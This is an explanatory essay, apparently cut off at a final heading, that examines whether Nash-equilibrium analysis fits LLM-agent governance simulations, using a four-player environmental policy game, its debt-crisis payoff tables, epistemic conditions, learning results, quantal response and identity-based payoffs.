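# Does Nash-equilibrium analysis apply to governance simulations with language-model agents?

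## Policy games and simulated stakeholders

A governance simulation models a policy dispute, with separate actors playing parties such as a government, an industry, a campaign group and the public. Researchers used to program these actors with fixed rules. Many now use large language models (LLMs) and give each one a description of its party and situation. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites simulations of shared-resource management, military escalation, law-making and votes in legislatures.

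Analysts often judge the results using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose consequences depend on what others choose. They write down what each party gains from every combination of choices and look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination in which no party would gain by changing only its own choice. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, doubt that this is the right framework for governance, because telling their agents who they were changed the agents' choices even though the gains stayed the same. They suggest that civic disputes may call for deliberation instead, a discussion in which participants give reasons and may change their views or aims.

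Do such results show that equilibrium analysis does not apply to governance simulations with LLM agents, or only that the agents were not playing the game the analyst wrote down? Would a model of governance as structured deliberation toward an agreement nearly everyone can accept do any better on the same tests?

### The environmental policy game

Manoranjan and Gaikwad use a game small enough to set out in full. It has four players with two actions each.

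| Player | Persona, in brief | Action that favours the environment | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrialist | Runs a large manufacturing group; prefers profit and flexibility, but scandals could bring harsh regulation | Clean: invest in clean production at lower short-term margins | Pollute: maximise profit under lax controls |
| Government | Elected; weighs public welfare, growth and political cost | Regulate: impose and enforce environmental rules | No regulation: keep the status quo |
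| Activist | Coordinates pressure for climate action; campaigns use up resources, silence loses momentum | Campaign: mobilise media and protests | No campaign: save resources for a better moment |
| Citizen | Speaks for consumers and voters; green products cost more now but bring cleaner communities later | Support green: pay more and vote for environmental policy | Buy cheap: put low prices first |

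An action profile specifies one action for each player, so four players with two actions each have 2⁴ = 16 possible profiles. In the profile called the Green Transition, all four players take the action that favours the environment, and in the Tragedy of the Commons, none of them do. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the latter phrase famous in 1968, using it for shared resources that people ruin by each following their own interest.

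Each player is an LLM agent, a language model prompted to choose actions. The prompt first gives the player's name and a persona, which describes who the agent is and what it cares about. It then gives a scenario told as a one-paragraph story, the two available actions with a one-line description of each, and an instruction to reply with one action and a short rationale. In one scenario, a trade embargo cuts off imports of green technology and polluting factories earn seven times their normal profit. In another, a global carbon tax of $200 a ton costs polluters more than they earn. Game theorists call the wording and story around a game its framing, as distinct from its payoffs. The designer can state the payoffs in the prompt or leave the agent to infer them from the story.

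The same model answers separately for each of the four players. No agent sees the others' choices, so the moves count as simultaneous. A program combines the four answers into one action profile and checks whether it is an equilibrium.

For each of 53 scenarios, Manoranjan and Gaikwad chose which outcome should be stable, constructed payoffs that made it stable, and then produced a narrative to match. They did not measure any real manufacturer's profits. These are stated payoffs, meaning the values the designer wrote down, which may differ from what a player cares about.

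Other simulations have no payoff table. *InsNet-CRAFTY v1.0* (Zeng, Brown and colleagues, 2025) links a network of LLM agents to a computer model of land use. Two lobbyists, two advisers and two bodies that run policy, one for meat production and one for protected areas, all report to a high-level institution modelled loosely on the European Commission. That institution sets budgets and goals, the two operating bodies turn them into measures such as subsidies and taxes, and the land-use model simulates how farmers and other land users respond. In trial runs, the high-level institution moved in small steps and left one operating body in deficit and the other in surplus. To test whether that outcome is an equilibrium, an analyst would first have to specify how much each body values meat, protected land and money.

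### Payoffs and equilibrium in the debt crisis

One of the 53 scenarios is a debt crisis. A payoff is the number a game assigns to a player for each combination of everyone's actions. The table shows the Industrialist's payoffs in this scenario, rearranged so that each row holds the other three players' actions fixed.

| Government | Activist | Citizen | Industrialist pollutes | Industrialist produces cleanly |
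|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | No campaign | Buy cheap | 15.0 | −0.5 |
| No regulation | No campaign | Support green | 14.0 | 1.5 |
| No regulation | Campaign | Buy cheap | 13.5 | −0.5 |
| No regulation | Campaign | Support green | 12.5 | 1.5 |
| Regulate | No campaign | Buy cheap | 12.0 | 0.5 |
| Regulate | No campaign | Support green | 11.0 | 2.5 |
| Regulate | Campaign | Buy cheap | 10.5 | 0.5 |
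| Regulate | Campaign | Support green | 9.5 | 3.0 |

A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff available, given what the others do. Comparing the payoffs within a row identifies it. If nobody puts any pressure on the Industrialist (top row), polluting yields 15.0 and clean production −0.5, so polluting is the best response. If everybody does (bottom row), polluting still yields more, 9.5 against 3.0. The same is true in every row, so polluting is a dominant action, meaning one that gives a player a higher payoff than any alternative, whatever the others do. Dominance requires only that polluting yield more within each row, but here its lowest payoff in any row (9.5) exceeds the highest payoff for clean production in any row (3.0).

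When the Industrialist pollutes, regulation lowers its payoff by 3.0, a campaign by 1.5 and green consumers by 1.0. Together they lower it by 5.5, which leaves polluting well ahead of clean production. If the rest of the table stayed the same, regulation would have to lower the polluting payoff by more than 9.5, over three times its present effect, before clean production became the best response even to full pressure from the other three players.

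A Nash equilibrium is an action profile in which every player's action is a best response to the others' actions. In symbols, write a for the profile, aᵢ for player i's action in it, a₋ᵢ for everyone else's actions and uᵢ for player i's payoff. The profile is an equilibrium if

uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

for every player i and every other action bᵢ that the player could take. The Industrialist's table alone rules out half of the 16 profiles. Any profile with clean production fails the test, since the Industrialist would gain at least 6.5 by switching, and the Green Transition is one of those profiles. The table cannot show that the Tragedy of the Commons passes. That also takes a Government that would not gain by regulating alone, an Activist that would not gain by campaigning alone and a Citizen that would not gain by paying more for green goods alone.

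Manoranjan and Gaikwad built 12 scenarios, including the debt crisis, so that the Tragedy of the Commons is an equilibrium and the Green Transition is not. They call these "Tragedy-dominant". In the other 41, which they call "Green-dominant", the Green Transition is an equilibrium and the Tragedy of the Commons is not. Neither label means that every player has a dominant action. The labels also don't cover the 14 unnamed profiles, some of which may be equilibria too. Game theorists use the term "equilibrium selection" for the question of which equilibrium the players end up in when a game has several.

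An equilibrium can be a bad outcome. The Tragedy of the Commons is stable in the debt crisis because no player gains by changing strategy alone, even though all four might gain by changing together.

### Four uses of a simulation

If the agent playing the Industrialist picks clean production in the debt crisis, that choice is a mistake according to the table. Whether it is also a fault in the simulation depends on the simulation's purpose, and people build such simulations for at least four purposes.

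One purpose of a policy game is to find rules that would be stable if the parties followed their incentives. A legislator might ask how heavy a penalty has to be before polluting is no longer profitable. In the debt crisis example, arithmetic gives the answer, 9.5, without a language model, and an agent's choice of clean production doesn't affect it. LLM agents become useful here when a rule is hard to analyse or easy to misunderstand. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of rules that pair up participants in a market, treats the performance of those rules as depending partly on how participants understand and respond to them. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports an experiment in which changes to the rules of interaction altered the collective outcome while the agents' preferences, payoff instructions and identities stayed fixed. Equilibrium analysis can account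 for such a result, since changing who moves first, or who may talk to whom, changes the game.

Another purpose is to predict what deployed AI agents will do. The study is then of the agent's own behaviour, not that of a person it simulates, and if the agent picks clean production against its owner's interest, the owner will want to know. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents running on the company's Claude models bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees, without human intervention once trading began. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The company varied the model in parallel runs, and the same broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when the stronger model represented the seller and $38 when the weaker one did. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference after controlling for the higher asking prices of the people who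 gave them.

Agents of this kind have also been applied to governance. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform on which AI agents deliberate for the people they represent. Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested a similar process with 746 participants, most of whom would still have preferred to take part themselves. Instructions did matter in that study, where an agent had more influence on the policy if its instructions made it wordier or less cooperative. The effect of prompts in a flea market is evidently a poor guide to their effect in a policy discussion.

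Equilibrium is clearly useful in this second kind of work as a measure of competence. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) examines whether agents bargaining in a supply chain advance the interests of the firms they act for, and explicitly not whether they bargain like humans. Its benchmark is Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium, which extends Nash's idea to games where players move in turn and know different things. Researchers can use it to see where an agent loses money, for instance by delaying or by accepting a deal that is worse than no deal.

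Predicting people is more demanding, because the Industrialist's clean choice is now right only if real manufacturers in a debt crisis would make it. Neither the payoff table nor a fluent rationale can show that they would. The simulation has to be judged by its fidelity, meaning how closely its range of outcomes matches that of the people it represents. Few studies check this. Le and colleagues cite a review of 35 studies with LLM-based agents, of which 15 relied on subjective plausibility alone. In their own test, they gave models only evidence labelled as earlier than a policy decision and scored the forecasts against later records and expert analyses. A single prompt covering all 34 stakeholder roles predicted who would benefit and who would lose better than separate agents for each role, by 0.07 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The labels for that comparison came from another language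 model's reading of the expert analyses, so the exact gap should be treated with some caution. But the single prompt did better with all three models tested, which counts against the assumption that giving each stakeholder its own agent makes a forecast more accurate.

Simple rules can also outperform more complex models. On 99 bills, a rule based only on whether a bill was before the US federal legislature predicted passage with a balanced accuracy of 0.86, compared with 0.80 for a model given the text. In *Too Human to Model*, Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025) consider LLM agents usable for predicting an individual's choice among a few actions in a well-defined setting, but unreliable for forecasting how a whole system will develop. The environmental policy game requires predicting both four individual choices and their combined outcome.

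The remaining purpose is to bring out arguments that a discussion would otherwise miss. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tried this in a student assembly on campus sustainability. Its 19 delegates were young, educated and already committed to the cause. A tool transcribed their conversation, proposed three absent stakeholders and wrote objections each might raise. Several of these personas were local small-business owners worried about cost, and the delegates put questions about small businesses on their list for an expert panel. GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public* describes a similar government tool, which uses AI personas to help officials find blind spots in public messages before release.

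For this purpose, the Industrialist's rationale matters far more than its choice. Disagreement can be a useful result. *KITA AI* (Curto, 2026) presents a system in which stakeholder agents debate a policy, and if they fail to converge, the system reports this to the policymaker with the reasons behind each position. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (Chen, 2026) makes the related point that differences between runs are noise to someone who wants a forecast but show someone exploring a problem which conditions matter.

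None of this requires the personas to be accurate, which is also a danger. A worry about costs can be worth including on the panel's list even if no local shopkeeper holds it, but one delegate feared that the tool could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices".

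## What equilibrium analysis assumes about the players

An analyst needs assumptions about the players to predict their behavior from a payoff table. Nash-equilibrium analysis uses five such assumptions. An agent that departs from an equilibrium may have violated any of them, and some violations are much stronger evidence against equilibrium analysis than others.

### The five assumptions

The analyst first fixes who the players are and what each can do. In the environmental policy game, the Industrialist can't lobby the Government, move its factories abroad or offer the Activist a ten-year timetable, and no court or trade union can join. Such moves make up much of real policy-making.

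Each player must also know its own payoffs. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) worked out what players must know for an equilibrium to follow. They regard this assumption as close to a tautology, since a payoff can stand for whatever the player expects to get. The assumption is more demanding for an LLM agent. Manoranjan and Gaikwad withhold the payoff table in half of their conditions, so the agent has to guess how much polluting is worth.

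Equilibrium analysis assumes that the players are rational. In Aumann and Brandenburger's definition, a rational player chooses the action with the highest expected payoff given its beliefs. The player doesn't have to be selfish, because payoffs can reflect concern for other people, and its beliefs don't have to be true.

Equilibrium analysis also assumes that players correctly predict what the others will do. This is separate from assuming that they maximise their payoffs, because a player that maximises against a wrong prediction can miss its best response to what the others actually do.

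Finally, equilibrium analysis assumes that the players' choices don't depend on how the game is described. The definition of equilibrium uses only the players, actions and payoffs, so renaming "pollute" as "option B", or replacing the factories with fishing fleets while keeping the same payoffs, doesn't change the equilibria. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, use the term "label independence" for a related property: if two actions swap payoffs, they also swap their probabilities of being chosen.

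Explicit payoffs and payoff-maximising agents are not enough in general to produce a Nash equilibrium, because the agents must also correctly predict what the others will do. Manoranjan and Gaikwad's design omits this condition. They expect payoff-maximising agents to reach an equilibrium once the payoffs are explicit, whatever the persona.

### What the players must know about one another

Aumann and Brandenburger first observe that if every player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others have chosen, then the choices form a Nash equilibrium. This follows almost directly from the definition, but it is little help in a game with simultaneous moves, such as the debt crisis.

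Their main results assume that players know each other's beliefs instead of each other's choices. These beliefs are called conjectures, and each is a player's probability estimate of what the others will do. A player "knows" a fact if they give it probability 1. A fact is mutually known if every player knows it. It is commonly known if every player also knows that every player knows it, and so on without end.

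Aumann and Brandenburger show that two players' conjectures about each other's actions form a Nash equilibrium if the payoffs, the players' rationality and the conjectures are mutually known, meaning that each player knows them. Suppose the players are Rowena and Colin, and Colin thinks Rowena might choose a particular action. He knows her payoffs, what she expects of him and that she is rational, so the action must be a best response to what she expects. The same reasoning applies to the actions Rowena thinks Colin might choose. Each conjecture therefore gives weight only to best responses to the other, as a mixed-strategy equilibrium requires. This two-player result needs no common knowledge, although many economists had supposed that equilibrium required common knowledge of the game or of the players' rationality.

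With three or more players, the payoffs and the players' rationality must still be mutual knowledge, but the conjectures must now be common knowledge. The players must also have a common prior, which means their probability estimates differ only because they have received different information.

One reason for the stronger conditions is that two players may disagree about what a third will do, which leaves no single forecast of the third player to test. But agreement doesn't solve the problem, as one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples shows. Rowena and Colin each show one side of a coin. Rowena wins if the sides match, and Colin wins if they differ. A third player, Matt, can take a sure payoff of 2 or bet on a match, which pays 3 if the sides match and nothing otherwise. In the only Nash equilibrium, Rowena and Colin each show heads half the time, independently. The bet is then worth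 1.5 on average, so Matt takes the sure 2.

Now suppose that Rowena and Colin share some information that Matt lacks, so Matt puts the chance of a match at three quarters. His expected payoff from betting is 3 × ¾ = 2.25, so he bets. All three players maximise their expected payoffs, know the payoffs and one another's conjectures, and agree that each coin on its own is fifty-fifty. They are still not in equilibrium, because Matt believes the two coins are correlated, and Nash equilibrium treats the players' choices as independent.

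A Citizen who expects the Government's and the Activist's actions to be correlated, perhaps because both follow the same opinion polls, is in Matt's position. The difficulty disappears when each player is certain what the others will do, because there is then no uncertainty to be correlated, but few stakeholders are that certain before a contested policy decision.

To show how one party might know what another believes, Aumann and Brandenburger describe a car buyer who knows a salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, and so knows what he expects of her. They add that they don't want to make too much of the story. A trade association and a ministry that have negotiated every year for decades might come close to knowing each other's beliefs. Four LLM agents that each answer a single prompt, without seeing any earlier play, have much less information about what the others believe.

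Aumann and Brandenburger point out that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can "blunder" into an equilibrium. An equilibrium outcome in a simulation is therefore weak evidence that the agents reasoned strategically. A failure to reach one is also ambiguous, because a player may have failed to maximise, misread its payoffs or guessed wrongly about the others. Wrong guesses are normal in games with simultaneous moves, and we can learn little about identity from them.

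### Why a dominant action is a harder test

Wrong guesses about what others will do can't explain why a player refuses a dominant action. In the debt crisis, polluting gains the Industrialist between 6.5, when all the other players apply pressure, and 15.5, when none of them do. Its expected gain is a weighted average of the gains under the eight combinations of the others' actions, so it is at least 6.5 whatever probabilities the Industrialist assigns to them. To choose polluting, the Industrialist only has to know its own payoffs and prefer higher ones. It doesn't have to predict the others' actions or know their payoffs.

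If an Industrialist understands the payoff table and still chooses clean production, its choice therefore contradicts not only Nash equilibrium but every theory in which players maximise those payoffs, including theories that let players hold false beliefs about one another. Economists make the same assumption outside game theory when they predict that a firm will buy the cheaper of two identical inputs, or that a tax on emissions will reduce them. A critic who rejects equilibrium analysis because of such a choice would also have to reject these predictions for the same agent.

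The other possibility is that the agent maximises something other than the stated payoffs, which may omit part of what it values, such as acting as its role prescribes. In that case the analyst has solved a game with the wrong payoffs, but equilibrium analysis itself may still be sound.

Agents' choices are less informative in games without dominant actions. If the Government's best response depends on whether the Activist campaigns, a Government that doesn't choose the equilibrium action may have wrongly predicted what the Activist would do, or it may have predicted correctly and still chosen badly. Manoranjan and Gaikwad's main measure doesn't separate these two failures, because it records only whether the whole four-player profile is an equilibrium.

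### Learning and evolution

Players who meet repeatedly may reach an equilibrium without working it out in advance, because they can learn what to expect. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and always choose a best response to them, eventually play as in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The result requires the players' initial beliefs to contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they don't rule out anything that can actually happen.

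John Nachbar later showed that players often can't both keep a grain of truth and respond optimally after every possible history of play, including histories that never occur. In 2022 Thomas Norman avoided this problem for many games by requiring accurate forecasts and good responses only along the path that play actually takes.

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, extends this work to LLM agents. An agent is "reasonably reasoning" if it meets two conditions:

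- It updates its beliefs about the others' strategies by Bayes' rule.
- After some finite time, its plan is always within a small margin ε of the best response to its own beliefs, in the situations that actually arise. This must hold for every margin, however small.

Kang proves that if all the agents satisfy these conditions and their initial beliefs contain a grain of truth, play eventually comes within ε of an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than ε by deviating. The game must repeat indefinitely, and every agent must see all past actions. The theorem also excludes a class of games in which learning and optimising conflict, such as rock-paper-scissors.

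An LLM doesn't reliably pick the best action, because it generates its answers by sampling. Kang models this as drawing one hypothesis about the opponents from the agent's current beliefs and then responding optimally to it. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the resulting loss is at most the probability that two draws would differ. An agent that assigns 90% probability to one hypothesis and 10% to another loses at most 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18. The loss vanishes as evidence accumulates if the agent's finite list of hypotheses includes the opponents' true strategy and play eventually rules out every hypothesis that calls for a different response.

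Kang tested the idea with two copies of the model Qwen 3.5-27B in five repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In the full procedure, the model picked the opponent's likely strategy from a list, and simulated play then determined the best reply. The prompt described a cooperative pattern and told the agent to expect the opponent to follow it. In rounds 190 to 200, agents with the full procedure followed the pattern 99.5% to 100% of the time. Agents that chose directly, or that only predicted the opponent's next move before choosing, never followed it. When the agents had to learn their payoffs from noisy private observations, the full procedure's score fell to between 73% and 79%. The guarantee therefore applies to a model combined with a planning procedure, which a persona prompt with two options does not provide.

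It also does not cover a game played once. Manoranjan and Gaikwad's agents each make one choice and never see the result, so they cannot learn from it. The Industrialist's persona mentions future regulation, but a one-round table cannot represent that.

Repetition can make cooperation rational even when it would be a mistake in a single round. In Kang's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 once, but can lose more than that if the other retaliates for several rounds. In the debt crisis, however, the Industrialist's worst payoff from polluting is higher than its best payoff from clean production. The other three players therefore cannot punish it severely enough to make permanent clean production worthwhile, so the Green Transition in every round would not be an equilibrium of the repeated game either.

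Evolution can justify equilibrium analysis even when the players don't reason. In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price analysed animal contests by asking which behaviour could resist invasion by a rare alternative. Such a behaviour must be a best response to itself, so a population in which everyone follows it is in a Nash equilibrium. Economists have applied the same logic to markets, where firms that lose money shrink or close and others copy those that succeed.

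How far this carries over depends on whether the payoffs in the table determine who survives. They might for a manufacturer in a debt crisis, but a campaign group can last for decades without winning a campaign if its members keep paying. An LLM agent with a persona written for one exercise has not been selected for success under that exercise's payoffs.

### Choosing among several equilibria

Many games have more than one equilibrium, so even perfect knowledge of the payoffs may not determine what the players will do. Suppose two people win a prize if both write "heads" or both write "tails", and nothing otherwise. Both outcomes are equilibria with the same payoffs. The economist Thomas Schelling put this problem to a group of people for *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. He also asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York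 without communicating. A majority picked the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

When a game has several equilibria, players may coordinate on one that stands out because of names, customs or shared experience, and that they expect each other to notice. Schelling called these focal points. If two players win by both saying "heads" or both saying "tails", a rule based only on payoffs could not favour heads, since swapping the two words leaves every payoff unchanged. Framing therefore has a place in equilibrium analysis, because the description of a game can supply shared expectations that the payoffs do not determine.

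Equilibrium analysis assumes that how a game is described doesn't change which strategy profiles are equilibria, but the description can still affect which equilibrium the players reach. For example, everyone driving on the right and everyone driving on the left are both equilibria, and drivers choose between them by local custom.

Everyone meant to use a focal point must be able to see it. In the environmental policy game, all four agents read the same scenario, so the scenario's story could serve as one. A persona is a weaker candidate because each agent sees only its own. Kang's cooperative pattern, a deliberate cue, reduced the agents' uncertainty about which of several equilibria to expect, although only the agents with the full planning procedure could follow it.

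Framing also can't make a non-equilibrium outcome an equilibrium. Clean production in the debt crisis is a losing choice under the stated payoffs, however the scenario is framed. Manoranjan and Gaikwad describe personas as shifting "equilibrium selection" toward the Green Transition, but none of their scenarios has both a green equilibrium and a tragic one. An agent that switches between those outcomes is therefore moving into or out of equilibrium, which focal points don't explain.

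### Noisy best responses

Real players make mistakes, and they make more of them when mistakes are cheap. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, built this into a theory. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often than worse ones but not always, and each takes the others' noise into account. The most common version uses the logit formula. If action j has expected payoff uⱼ, the player chooses it with probability

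P(j) = exp(λuⱼ) / Σₖ exp(λuₖ),

where the sum runs over all of the player's actions and λ is the player's sensitivity to payoffs. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random. As λ grows, the choice approaches a best response. With two actions, only the payoff gap matters:

P(better action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × gap)).

Solving for the equilibrium usually means finding all the players' probabilities at once, because each player's expected payoffs depend on how noisy the others are. The Industrialist has a dominant action, and its expected payoff gap must lie between 6.5 and 15.5 whatever the others do, so the limits on its behaviour can be calculated from these two values without solving for the other players.

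| Sensitivity λ | Probability of polluting if the gap is 6.5 | Probability of polluting if the gap is 15.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.998 | above 0.999 |

At a sensitivity (λ) of 0.1, the Industrialist produces cleanly in roughly a fifth to a third of runs, even with no persona or moral concern. Whether 0.1 is low depends on the payoff units. If the designer multiplied every payoff by ten, a sensitivity of 0.01 would give the same probabilities. The Industrialist's payoffs are invented points, so an analyst has to estimate λ from behaviour.

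Small individual error rates compound when a study checks whether all players chose their equilibrium actions together. If each of four players independently chose its equilibrium action with probability 0.82, all four would do so only 0.82⁴ ≈ 45% of the time. The rate of equilibrium outcomes can therefore be low even when each player usually chooses its equilibrium action.

Random errors in players' choices can also reinforce each other. In the traveller's dilemma, two people claim compensation for identical lost luggage. The airline pays both of them the lower claim, plus a bonus for the person who made it and minus a penalty for the other. Each wants to undercut the other slightly, so in the Nash equilibrium both make the lowest permitted claim. But if the other person's claim is uncertain, extreme undercutting is costly. Goeree and colleagues note that for some bonuses and penalties,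 the logit equilibrium puts almost all the probability near the highest claim.

Feedback of this kind can't make a dominated action more likely than the dominant one. Goeree and colleagues require, among other things, that an action with a higher expected payoff always be more likely than one with a lower payoff, so noise alone can't raise a dominated action's probability above one half. An Industrialist that chooses clean production in most of a large number of runs is therefore not simply making random mistakes about the stated payoffs.

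The limit holds only if the noise is restricted. Goeree and colleagues show this with a choice between payoffs of 1 and 2. Suppose the worse option's payoff also includes a random amount that equals +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. This amount averages zero, but the worse option comes out ahead nine times in ten. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) prove in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that, with enough freedom in choosing the noise, the theory can fit any behaviour in any game. It then explains nothing, so applications need a condition such as the one Goeree and colleagues impose.

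The usual versions of the theory also keep the assumption that labels don't matter. An error that favours "clean" because of the word, or because of what a responsible industrialist is supposed to do, is a systematic bias toward one action rather than noise in the theory's sense. An analyst who wants to keep the theory has to give that bias a value in the payoffs.

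## Whether identity and norms can be counted in the payoffs

An Industrialist that produces cleanly in the debt crisis may still be maximising its payoffs, if it cares about something the stated payoffs leave out. This is the main reply to Manoranjan and Gaikwad's case against equilibrium analysis. Game theorists generally intend payoffs to cover everything that motivates a player, including pride, loyalty and conscience. If the Industrialist values acting responsibly, the analyst should include that in the payoffs and solve the game again.

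Manoranjan and Gaikwad reproduce an answer from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that played the Industrialist in an economic crisis without seeing the payoffs. The model wrote that polluting was more profitable in the short term, but it chose clean production, citing its reputation, future penalties and ethics. These stated reasons may not be what produced its choice. If we take them at face value, reputation and penalties are ordinary business costs that the payoff table of a one-round game omits, and only the appeal to ethics requires a different kind of payoff.

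### Inferring payoffs from choices

The economist Ken Binmore defends a strong version of the reply, in which payoffs are revealed preferences: they summarise what a player would choose and don't cause the choice. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, describes Binmore's procedure for the prisoner's dilemma, where Adam and Eve each either cooperate or defect. The analyst finds out what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had cooperated. If he would defect, the analyst gives him a higher payoff for defecting in that case. The analyst then repeats this for the case where Eve has defected. If Adam would cooperate in either case, the game is not a prisoner's dilemma, and his cooperation doesn't contradict game theory.

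On this reading, clean production in the debt crisis shows only that the designer wrote down the wrong game. Binmore distinguishes modelling a game, which includes setting the payoffs, from analysing it, which means working out what players with those payoffs will do. Manoranjan and Gaikwad's complaint would then concern the payoffs they invented. Inventing payoffs is common, since Lehtinen notes that game theorists usually just postulate them.

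LLM agents make Binmore's procedure unusually practical. An experimenter could tell the Industrialist what the other three players have done, ask for its choice, and repeat this for all eight combinations of their actions. Each prompt can start a new conversation, so the agent's earlier answers don't influence its later ones, whereas a person's might.

Lehtinen accepts that payoffs can describe hypothetical choices like these, but denies that they settle what a player will do in the actual game, where it doesn't know the others' actions. Some preferences can't show up in choices. In an example Lehtinen takes from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth, and she decides whether to accept. Darcy may much prefer acceptance to refusal, but he can't choose between them. The Industrialist likewise can't choose between a world with regulation and one without.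 This limit matters more for judging equilibria than for finding them. The analyst can find a best response by comparing the Industrialist's two actions while holding everyone else's fixed, but calling an outcome a tragedy requires comparing outcomes that no single player can choose between.

A more serious problem is circularity. If the action the Industrialist chose had the higher payoff by definition, no choice could count against the theory. Binmore makes the same point about backward induction, a method of solving a game from its last move, which is compatible with any behaviour if the analyst can fill in the payoffs afterwards. Lehtinen concludes that payoffs should represent the players' preferences, and that their choices in a game can't define its payoffs. On this view, a player can irrationally choose a dominated action, and an analyst who attributes a hidden motive to the player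 needs evidence for it.

### An identity term for the Industrialist

Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*, gave one such motive a mathematical form. They write person j's payoff as

Uⱼ = Uⱼ(aⱼ, a₋ⱼ, Iⱼ),

where aⱼ is the person's own action, a₋ⱼ is everyone else's actions and Iⱼ is the person's identity, or self-image. Self-image in turn depends on several things:

Iⱼ = Iⱼ(aⱼ, a₋ⱼ; cⱼ, εⱼ, P).

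Here cⱼ stands for the social categories in which j places herself and others, εⱼ for her own characteristics, and P for prescriptions about how people in each category should look and behave. Her self-image suffers when she breaks the prescriptions for her own category, and it may also suffer when other people break prescriptions.

In the simplest version, the analyst adds a fixed identity term to an agent's payoff when it acts as its role prescribes. If the Industrialist's role prescribes clean production, the Industrialist will produce cleanly whenever the identity term exceeds what it would gain by polluting. The table below shows its best response for three sizes of identity term, with the gain from polluting taken from the debt-crisis payoffs.

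| Pressure from the other players | Gain from polluting | Identity term 5 | Identity term 12 | Identity term 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | Pollute | Pollute | Clean |
| Campaign only | 14.0 | Pollute | Pollute | Clean |
| Green consumers only | 12.5 | Pollute | Pollute | Clean |
| Regulation only | 11.5 | Pollute | Clean | Clean |
| Campaign and green consumers | 11.0 | Pollute | Clean | Clean |
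| Regulation and campaign | 10.0 | Pollute | Clean | Clean |
| Regulation and green consumers | 8.5 | Pollute | Clean | Clean |
| All three | 6.5 | Pollute | Clean | Clean |

Polluting remains dominant if the identity term is below 6.5, and clean production becomes dominant if it is above 15.5. The second threshold is a large value to attribute to a role, since it exceeds the Industrialist's highest payoff in the original table, 15.0.

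Between these two thresholds, the choice depends on what the Industrialist expects the others to do. Suppose its identity term is 12 and it thinks there is a probability p that all three others will apply pressure, and that otherwise none will. Its expected gain from polluting is 6.5p + 15.5(1 − p) = 15.5 − 9p. This falls below 12 when p is greater than about 0.39, so a moderately optimistic Industrialist produces cleanly, while a pessimistic one with the same values pollutes.

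An intermediate term also changes which outcomes can be stable. With a term of 12, the Tragedy of the Commons remains an equilibrium, because the Industrialist still prefers to pollute when nobody applies pressure. But the Industrialist no longer wants to leave the Green Transition, so that becomes a second equilibrium if the other three don't want to leave it either. Manoranjan and Gaikwad say that personas affect equilibrium selection, which doesn't fit the stated payoffs but could be correct for this amended game.

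Akerlof and Kranton's worked example has similar thresholds. A woman would gain V from an activity that her group disapproves of, but would lose Iₛ in self-image. If Iₛ is greater than V, she refrains. If it is smaller, she may still refrain because another member of the group, whose identity her behaviour threatens, would retaliate and make her lose a further L. The threat deters her if V is less than Iₛ + L, and it is credible if the other person would lose less by retaliating than by putting up with the offence. An activist's campaign against a polluter can work in the same way. In the debt crisis, a campaign on its own reduces the gain from polluting by 1.5, so it changes the behaviour only of an Industrialist whose identity term lies between 14.0 and 15.5.

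The evidence in *Economics and Identity* makes such motives plausible but doesn't measure them. Besides examples such as graduates' donations to their old universities, Akerlof and Kranton report a telephone survey of 70 households about a male carpenter who taunts a new female colleague. Of the respondents, 84% thought it at least somewhat likely that he did so because he felt less masculine when a woman did the same job. Just as many accepted the explanation that he and his friends feared they could no longer joke around.

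The term also may not reflect the Industrialist's identity. The persona describes someone who prefers profit and flexibility and worries about scandals, and nothing in it prescribes clean production. A preference for "clean" could come from the model's training instead. An experimenter could test this by estimating the term with and without the persona. If "Player 1" gives up as much profit to produce cleanly as the Industrialist does, the role isn't responsible.

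Payoffs can also depend on beliefs. Psychological game theory, which the economists John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced in 1989, covers players who care about what others expect or intend. Suppose the Industrialist feels guilty about disappointing the Citizen, and this guilt lowers its payoff from polluting by 20q, where q is its estimate of the probability the Citizen assigns to clean production. If q is 0.9, the 18-point loss makes it produce cleanly whatever the others do. If q is 0.3, the loss is only 6 points and it pollutes. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, and a story that changes the expectation can change the outcome. An ordinary payoff table can't represent this, because the payoff for the same four actions varies with q.

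### Commitments and rules

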